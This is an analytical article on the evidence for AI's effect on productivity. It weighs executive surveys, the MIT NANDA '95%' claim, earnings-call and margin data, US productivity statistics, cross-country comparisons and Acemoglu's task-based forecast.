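Managers often report AI usage because it is easy to count, but staff can inflate it, and "using AI" has no fixed meaning. TechInformed reports on a Federal Reserve note that compared three American surveys from late 2025. The surveys found that about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be true because large firms are more likely to adopt AI, and a firm can count as an adopter even if only one department uses it.

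Managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity, according to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Job cuts can also mislead, because they raise output per employee almost automatically. A firm that dismisses 10% of its staff and loses 5% of its output produces 5.6% more per remaining employee, whether or not AI does any of the work.

### What executives report

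Most published figures come from asking executives rather than from a comparison like the insurer's. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), is the largest careful survey of this kind. Working with central banks, they questioned executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. 89% said it had made no difference, and the average reported gain was 0.29%.

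Only 69% of the firms used any AI, so the 89% that reported no effect include firms that didn't use it. If none of the non-users reported an effect, about 16% of the users did. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so a small effect is unsurprising.

The sample is unusually good. Staff at the institutions running the American and British panels confirmed who the respondents were, and nobody was paid, so impostors had little reason to take part. But each executive had to imagine the same firm without AI, a comparison the insurer needed ten other offices to make. An executive whose firm had gained 1% could easily have missed it. The 0.29% average also depends on the economists' choice to count every gain below 5% as 2.5%. If most of those gains were nearer 1%, the average would be lower.

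The same executives expect much more from the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. The average forecast for productivity growth from AI is 2.3% among American executives, 1.9% among British executives, and 0.9% among German and Australian executives. But 60% of executives expect no effect.

Executives' record of forecasting sales suggests discounting these forecasts somewhat. In one of the panels, a firm that forecast sales growth 10 points higher than another firm's grew only about 5 points faster. The sales forecasts were useful but too extreme, and executives have much more practice predicting sales than predicting the effects of AI.

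Yotzov and colleagues also asked about 3,000 American employees, who expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 0.9% and employment by 0.5% over three years. American executives expected to employ 1.2% fewer people. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) adds that about two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people, though this figure comes from a follow-up question to some of the British firms. Staff who are now being asked to document their work may therefore be more optimistic about employment at their firms than the people who will decide it.

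### Why a second survey found gains

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 American finance executives, who estimated on average that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. The economists also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. This implied a gain of only 0.6%, with about 0.8% in finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and lower-skill services. For 2026, the executives' forecasts implied a gain of 1.8% overall and more than 2% in finance and high-skill services.

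The two surveys look contradictory mainly because one headlined the share of firms with no gain and the other headlined the average gain. The March version of Baslandze and colleagues' paper shows that the median firm's gain in 2025 was zero on both measures. The implied gain was zero or less in at least three-quarters of firms and 3% or more in about a tenth. That is close to Yotzov's finding that about one firm in ten saw any effect.

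The remaining difference comes largely from the survey questions. An executive asked about "output per worker" can count faster reports and better decisions, while "sales per employee" includes only what customers paid for. Baslandze's team also treated any gain above 10% as 15%, whereas the highest value in Yotzov's survey was 7.5%. The mix of firms may matter too, because Baslandze's team added members of finance associations and Duke University alumni to their regular panel. The period covered doesn't help explain the gap, since three years of AI should have produced a larger gain than one.

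Baslandze and colleagues think that executives perceive gains before revenue reflects them. In all four groups of industries, the gain executives perceived in 2025 roughly matches the implied gain they expected in 2026, which supports this view. But the same people supplied both figures, so the match shows only that they expect sales to catch up with their impressions. Another possible explanation is that some of the perceived gain doesn't exist, as with the programmers who felt faster while working more slowly. The revenue and employment changes that the executives report for 2026 will help show which explanation is right.

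Neither survey subtracts what firms spend on AI, which is mostly subscriptions, services and training. The median firm in the March data had revenue of $46 million and 118 employees, or roughly $390,000 per employee, so a 0.6% gain is worth about $2,300 per employee. That is well above the cost of a subscription, but some of the extra revenue pays for materials and other purchases.

### The claim that 95% saw no return

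The most widely repeated figure on company gains is much weaker evidence. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return on $30 billion to $40 billion of spending on generative AI. News reports often presented this as the share of AI projects that had failed.

The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and collected 153 survey answers from senior leaders at four industry conferences. People at such conferences are not a random sample of business. If the 5% that succeeded is a share of the 52 organisations, that is about three of them. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could then be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

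The definition of success matters more than the sample. An organisation counted as a success only if it was using a task-specific AI tool that users or executives credited with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had succeeded. The 95% that did not succeed therefore include the 80% that had never run a pilot, half of which had never looked into a tool. Of the organisations that had run a pilot, one in four succeeded.

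General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did far better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. The report's headline figure excludes them on the grounds that they helped individuals without changing profits. That may be true, but a company whose staff save time with a chatbot has still had some return.

Project NANDA's study had no baseline or comparison group, and it allowed about six months for results to appear. A redesign like the one factories needed for electric motors would nearly always have taken longer than that to show results. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its report recommends agents that learn and remember as the solution. The study does suggest that many companies had trouble getting specialised tools past the pilot stage in early 2025, before the present generation of agents.

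### Why the percentages range from 5% to 39%

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,993 people in mid-2025 and found that 39% said AI had some effect on their organisation's operating profit. That is a far lower threshold than the one behind the earlier figure of 5%. Most of the 39% put the effect at less than 5% of operating profit. In a company with a 10% profit margin, 5% of profit is 0.5% of revenue, so McKinsey's figure is compatible with the small average gains in the executive surveys.

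| Survey | What counted as a gain | Share with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Project NANDA | Specialised tool in use, with a marked and lasting effect | 5% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any effect on sales per employee over three years, including a few losses | 11% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied | AI's effect on revenue minus its effect on employment, 2025 | Between 10% and 25% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, perceived | Executive's own estimate of output per worker, 2025 | Between 25% and 50% |
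| McKinsey, 2025 | Any effect on operating profit | 39% |

Respondents choose what to credit to AI, and people who have championed a project may credit it with profits it did not bring. But the executive surveys would miss cost savings that do not raise sales per employee. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's newer survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

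They also found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures measure use, so they don't show whether the larger companies are gaining more.

### What earnings calls reveal

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, follow the first two steps more closely than any of these surveys. They used an AI model to search 340,361 earnings calls, in which listed companies discuss their results with investors, for evidence that the company was using or investing in AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it had given such evidence in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that had never become adopters but had similar size, growth and profits beforehand.

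Over the whole period, adopting AI made no clear difference to revenue per employee. But before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, growth in adopters' revenue per employee was about 1.4 percentage points a year lower than that of their pairs. After the release, it was about 1.6 points higher, while employment grew 0.7 points more slowly. Rice and Guerrini read this as the fall and early rise of a J-curve, along with AI beginning to replace labour.

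The rise is uncertain. The effects that fit the data range from slightly below zero to about 3.3 points, and there are faint signs that adopters were already diverging from their pairs beforehand. Adopters' profit margins also rose by about 2 points after ChatGPT, but they had diverged clearly enough beforehand that this result deserves little weight. The later period also includes both newcomers and companies that had started years before, so we can't tell from it whether generative AI works better than older AI or the early adopters had simply had time to adjust.

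The study's other weakness is that companies can talk about AI without using it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on these calls. Investors like to hear it, and a company that is cutting staff for other reasons may present the cuts as a move to AI. Such companies could account for part of the slower growth in employment.

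### Slok's claim of no payoff outside technology

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looks at profits instead of opinions. In October 2026 several outlets, including TechRadar (Moore, 2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*), reported his claim that AI had paid off only for technology companies. Peck reports the data behind the claim, which show flat revenue per worker and profit margins at the S&P 500 companies outside the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant technology firms including Microsoft and Nvidia. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the seven firms' margins rose from about 15% to 25%, while those of the other 493 stayed near 10%, according to Fortune (2026).

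In an August note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, Slok (2026) examined margins sector by sector. Health care margins had halved since 2015, consumer staples were stuck near 6%, and the few improvements looked like an ordinary recovery. Slok concluded that AI was raising margins for the companies selling it but not for those buying it.

These figures come from real accounts, which is an advantage over every survey in the table. But the 493 companies have no comparison group, so nobody knows what their margins would have been without AI. They also include many light users. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American firms use AI only lightly or not at all. A health care company's margin depends far more on drug prices and insurers' payments than on its use of chatbots.

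Small gains would not show up in such data. Suppose a company has a 10% profit margin and spends 30% of its revenue on wages. If AI raises productivity by 0.6%, as Baslandze's figures imply, and the company keeps all of the saving, its margin rises to about 10.2%. A 5% gain would add about 1.5 points, which should be visible if most companies had it. Even a large gain can leave margins flat, because competition may force companies to pass it on to customers in lower prices or to staff in higher pay. Slok's data are good evidence that the typical large buyer of AI has not had a big gain and kept it as profit, but not that it has had no gain at all.

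Slok had been less definite in February, saying that AI's effects might be following a J-curve, according to Fortune (2026). McKinsey's finding that large companies are expanding their use of agents also casts some doubt on the claim that companies outside technology are pulling back on AI, though McKinsey's respondents include technology firms.

The best evidence that company gains are not zero comes from studies that compare adopters with other firms using company accounts. In *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) linked a survey of Italian firms to their balance sheets and staff records. They compared changes at firms that did and did not adopt AI, and found that adoption raised both labour productivity and profitability. Only about 10% of the firms used AI in 2024, so even a substantial gain among them would have little effect on a national average.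 A Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms, cited by Cebr (2026), found that adoption raised revenue per employee by about 4%.

Unlike the online retailer's tests of seven of its own processes, neither study assigned AI at random, so a firm that adopts AI may also be improving in other ways. But their results and Slok's can both be right. If a quarter of companies had a 4% gain and kept all of it, each would add about 1.2 points to its margin under the same assumption about wages. The average margin across all companies would rise by 0.3 points, which is too small to see on a chart where whole sectors move by several points.

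## Judging whether a national economy has gained

A gain at a quarter of companies may not show up in an average profit margin or in national statistics. National productivity figures also change for reasons unrelated to AI, including revisions to earlier estimates. On 8 December 2026, for example, the US government raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest rate since 2020.

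### The official figures

Both numbers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau measures labour productivity by dividing an index of output, adjusted for price changes, by an index of hours worked, including those of owners and unpaid family workers. The headline figure covers nonfarm business, which excludes farms, government and non-profit bodies.

The bureau states quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is the growth a full year at that pace would bring. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% in the third quarter, as output grew and hours did not, and the bureau reports this as 4.9%.

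| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% (first estimate 2.1%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annual rate | 4.9% (first estimate 3.6%) |

Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since 2019, up from 1.5% a year over the previous 12 years. If it had kept growing at the slower rate, it would now be about 5% lower. But 2.3% is only about average since 1947, so some of the improvement may be a recovery from unusually weak years. Almost half of the period since 2019 was also before ChatGPT came out.

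Workers have received little of the latest productivity gain. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

### Why one quarter says little

The first estimate of a quarter's productivity growth relies on incomplete data. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the government raised its estimate of the quarter's economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3% between the two productivity releases. The productivity revision raised estimated output per hour by only about 0.3%, but stating growth as an annual rate multiplies such errors by about four.

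Productivity growth also varies widely between quarters. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a data series from a regional branch of the US central bank, puts growth in output per hour at 4.6%, 2.3%, 0.1% and 1.2% in the four quarters to mid-2026. The winter slowdown and partial spring recovery did not come from a matching fall and rise in AI use.

Some of the swings come from the business cycle. Firms rarely dismiss staff as soon as sales fall, so output per hour tends to drop early in a downturn and jump when orders return. If a storm brings the claims office 440 claims in a week instead of 400, and the handlers skip their breaks to settle them all, output per hour rises by 10% even though nobody has found a better method. Economists call this a rise in utilisation, meaning the office is working its staff and equipment harder.

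Changes in who has a job also affect average productivity. Suppose 90 workers each produce $80 of output an hour and ten produce $30, an average of $75. If five of the ten lose their jobs, the average rises by 3%, to about $77.40, even though total output falls by 2%. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites lower immigration and fewer temporary jobs as examples of such changes in the United States.

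Building a data centre counts as output straight away, long before anyone knows whether the AI inside it is useful. The effect on growth is smaller than the spending suggests, because many of the servers come from abroad and national accounts subtract imports. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimate that investment in software, computers, data centres and power contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026. But the net contribution varied widely, and imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

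Once it is running, the new equipment also raises output per hour, an effect economists call capital deepening. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports that output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% between 2005 and 2022. Capital investment and higher utilisation contributed an estimated 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5, nearly double their earlier contribution, so together they account for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point rise in growth.

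Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation and workers' skills, grew by 0.7% a year, up from 0.5%. In the boom of 1996 to 2004 it grew by 2%.

Growth from capital deepening fades when firms stop investing, so total factor productivity is the better guide to lasting gains, though it is harder to measure than output per hour. *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) reports that total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation, had grown by 1.11% a year since ChatGPT came out, slightly below its historical average of 1.23%. That estimate seems to run only to the end of 2025. The San Francisco Fed's series then fell at annual rates of more than 2% in each of the next two quarters, enough to bring the average down to about Li's 0.7%. A strong third quarter could push it back up.

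The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the United States has entered a lasting period of high productivity growth. It uses a statistical model that looks for shifts between fast and slow periods in past data. At the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on total factor productivity. The model gave a similarly uncertain result with data only up to 1997, two years into the computer boom, so national figures can't be relied on to confirm a boom while it is happening.

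### The dispute over the cause

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude that AI's effect on US productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects later.

Syverson makes the same point about timing in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, but he is more open to AI having contributed. Other causes may have started the acceleration, and AI may be adding to it now. He thinks AI becomes more plausible as an important driver the longer the acceleration lasts.

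Comparing industries is a better test than comparing dates. If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson measured how much each sector's contribution to national growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the share of firms using AI. Sectors with more AI use tended to improve more, but the link was weak and could be due to chance. Retail weakened the link because it improved a lot while using little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky.

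Çakır Melek and Miller of the Kansas City Fed found a stronger link up to mid-2025. Industries with AI use ten percentage points higher tended to grow about two percentage points a year faster. But AI use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national growth had risen. An industry can grow quickly and still be too small to add much to national growth. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than that of the information sector, which uses far more AI.

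Industries that suit AI were already growing faster than others before it arrived. Soto and colleagues divided the economy into industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. The high-exposure group grew faster, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time. A widening gap between their growth rates would point to an effect of AI.

The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) allows for this by comparing each industry with its own pre-pandemic trend. Between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, industries where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher had 2.9 percentage points more cumulative productivity growth relative to that trend. The economists say the estimate does not show that AI caused the growth.

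The size of the estimate supports their caution. About 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs in early 2026. If every ten points of AI use added 2.9 points to productivity, AI would have raised national productivity by about 12 points in three years. But a St. Louis Fed report from November 2025, quoted by Stephens (2026) in *Thousands of executives aren't seeing AI productivity boom*, put all of the country's excess productivity growth since ChatGPT's release at 1.9%. An earlier St. Louis Fed comparison also implies an effect that looks too large. According to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, productivity grew 2.7 points faster relative to trend in industries whose workers reported saving one percentage point more of their time with AI. Saving 1% of working time can raise output per hour by about 1%, so something else must have been helping the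 same industries.

The most recent data are the best evidence that AI is having an effect. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecoms and data centres, rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% nationally, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Productivity in the sector had long grown faster than in the rest of the economy, at 7.7% a year since 2010, but 13.7% is well above that rate.

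Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes a calculation by the analyst Eric Basmajian, who grouped together three AI-heavy industries (information, finance and professional services). Their output per worker has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from a trend of 2.2%, while growth in the rest of the private economy rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The three industries produce about a quarter of private output and have about 15% of the jobs. They account for roughly two-thirds of the overall improvement when weighted by output (0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7 percentage points, against 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.4), and half when weighted by jobs.

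That is a large share for three industries, but between a third and a half of the improvement came from industries that use little AI. AI also doesn't account for all of the gain in those three. In the information sector, output rose by 35% from the end of 2022 to mid-2026 while employment fell by 10%, so output per job rose by 50%. On the sector's earlier trend, it would have risen by about 26%. Some of the job cuts also reversed companies' excess hiring during the pandemic.

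According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics thinks overhiring no longer explains job cuts at technology companies, because they kept shedding staff while their output boomed. He concludes that AI is already making a large contribution. The economist Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in individual studies were not yet visible in national data, but after a large upward revision in March 2026 he decided that they were.

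Part of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. Li also found that the industries adopting AI fastest did not contribute more to growth than before, with professional services the main exception, but her industry data stop in 2025. The Kansas City data stop in mid-2025, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis by June 2026. The information sector's best year came largely after the first two datasets ended. The sceptics' case is therefore better supported for 2023 to 2025 than for 2026.

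Time savings give a rough limit on AI's contribution. The St. Louis Fed's surveys found that generative AI saved 1.6% of all American working hours by 2025, which could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT came out, according to Vistage. That is about half a point a year, if people judged their savings correctly and used all the saved time for work. If only half the saved time became output, the gain is a quarter of a point a year. Executives reported an average gain of 0.29% over three years, or only a tenth of a point a year. Compared with Syverson's acceleration of 0.7 points a year, these figures suggest that AI caused a minority of it up to 2025, and possibly very little. The surveys don't cover the agents that companies began using widely afterwards.

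### Outside the United States

If AI were the main cause of the American rise in productivity, productivity should also have risen in other countries that use it. Human Resources Director reports that John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found barely any rise in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. He thinks the rise comes mainly from the American technology sector and began in 2022, as interest rates rose, well before today's AI agents.

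The comparison is weaker evidence against an AI effect than it seems, because other countries use AI less. In the *Mind the Gap* surveys, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 36% of British and 26% of Italian workers. The gap in hours is wider. Americans spent 5.2% of their working time using AI, about twice the British share and more than three times the Italian one. So if AI had caused the entire American acceleration of 0.7 points a year, Britain could expect only about 0.35 points, which a few bad quarters would hide.

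Within Europe, countries and industries where more firms had adopted AI tended to have faster productivity growth, much as in the United States. American interest rates or overhiring can't easily explain the European pattern, though richer and better-run industries may adopt any new technology sooner. American output per hour grew by 88% between 1995 and 2025, against 30% in the euro area, so the United States would probably have outpaced Europe in these years even without generative AI.

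### Acemoglu's forecast as a calculation

The best-known sceptical forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It concludes that it is "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI, as Wells (2026) quotes it in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*. The core of it is one multiplication:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saved on those tasks

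As with industries, a saving counts in proportion to the task's share of the economy.

Acemoglu estimated that firms would profitably use AI to change 4.6% of the economy's work, weighted by value, within ten years. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work, then took 23% of that because a study of computer vision had found that automation would pay for itself in only about 23% of suitable cases.

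For the cost saved, he averaged a saving of 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing trial and one of 14% from an early version of the customer-support study, which gives 27%. That applies only to labour, which is a little over half of the cost of these tasks (53.5%), so the total saving is 14.4%. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered it to 0.53%, because the trials had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Labour productivity would rise somewhat more, since firms also buy equipment to go with a better technology. If labour receives 60% of income, a standard growth model turns 0.66% into about 1.1%, or a tenth of a point a year.

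Two of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. The 23% came from systems that read images, which were expensive to build for each use, while a firm can put one language model to work on many tasks. Soto and colleagues also show that chip costs have fallen steeply. The 20% reflects what models could do in 2023, before agents could finish software tasks that take a person a week. American workers already spent 5.2% of their hours using AI in early 2026, more than the 4.6% of tasks that he expected it to affect after a decade. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but 4.6% is no longer a believable ceiling.

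The saving of 27% has held up better. A meta-analysis of 45 studies put the average gain on a task at 7 to 17%. Current tools produce larger gains in programming, but checking and rework still reduce the saving in much other work.

The formula also counts only existing tasks that become cheaper, so it leaves out new products and faster invention. Carollo and colleagues note that AI already seems to be speeding up research and development. Acemoglu did consider new tasks, but he thought some, such as manipulating people online, would do harm.

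The table keeps his method and changes the inputs. The first row is his, and the others are illustrations.

| Share of work AI can affect | Share of that worth changing | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 60% | 27% | 1.7% | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 60% | 27% | 4.3% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 6.4% | 0.6 points |
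| 70% | 80% | 40% | 12.0% | 1.1 points |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, fairly ordinary disagreements about each one produce forecasts that differ by a factor of 18. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's framework and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. Most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3 points, according to BMO, a Canadian bank. McKinsey has forecast 0.1 to 0.6 points a year up to 2040, provided firms redesign their work and use the freed hours well. The BMO and McKinsey figures are for labour productivity, so they are slightly less optimistic than the same numbers in the table would be.

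The first row is now too pessimistic. The last row requires AI to cut labour costs by 40% on more than half of the economy's work, and no evidence from ordinary firms comes close to showing that. The rows in between differ mainly in how much of the average firm's work is eventually reorganised. Better models make that reorganisation easier but do not guarantee it.

### What a real slowdown would look like

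A real slowdown would last for years and would still be there after the revisions. The national figure alone would take a long time to show one. Suppose that annual growth normally varies by 1.3 points around its trend (one standard deviation). The margin of error on an average of n years is then roughly

2 × 1.3 ÷ √n

The margin is 1.3 points either way over four years and 0.8 over ten. Growth since 2019 differs from growth between 2007 and 2019 by 0.8 points, so it could take about a decade to be confident that the country had fallen back to the old rate.

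Other data would give an earlier warning. If AI were causing the damage, the industries that use it most would fall below their earlier trends, while those that use little would not. Countries that use more AI would slow more than similar countries that use less. Total factor productivity would weaken even after economists allowed for a recession, and it would not recover. A temporary dip would not be enough evidence, because the J-curve also predicts one.

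The data for late 2026 show only one of these signs: the industries that use AI most have sped up. Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation, fell by 0.4% in the year to mid-2026. This is weak evidence because the series is volatile and covers only four quarters here, and labour productivity grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter.

Headline productivity growth could also slow for reasons largely unrelated to whether AI works. If technology companies cut back on data centres and utilisation returned to normal, the combined contribution of investment and utilisation could fall from Li's 1.3 points a year to its old level of about 0.7. Growth in output per hour would then drop from 2.5% to 1.9%, even if every claims office in the country went on using its AI as before.
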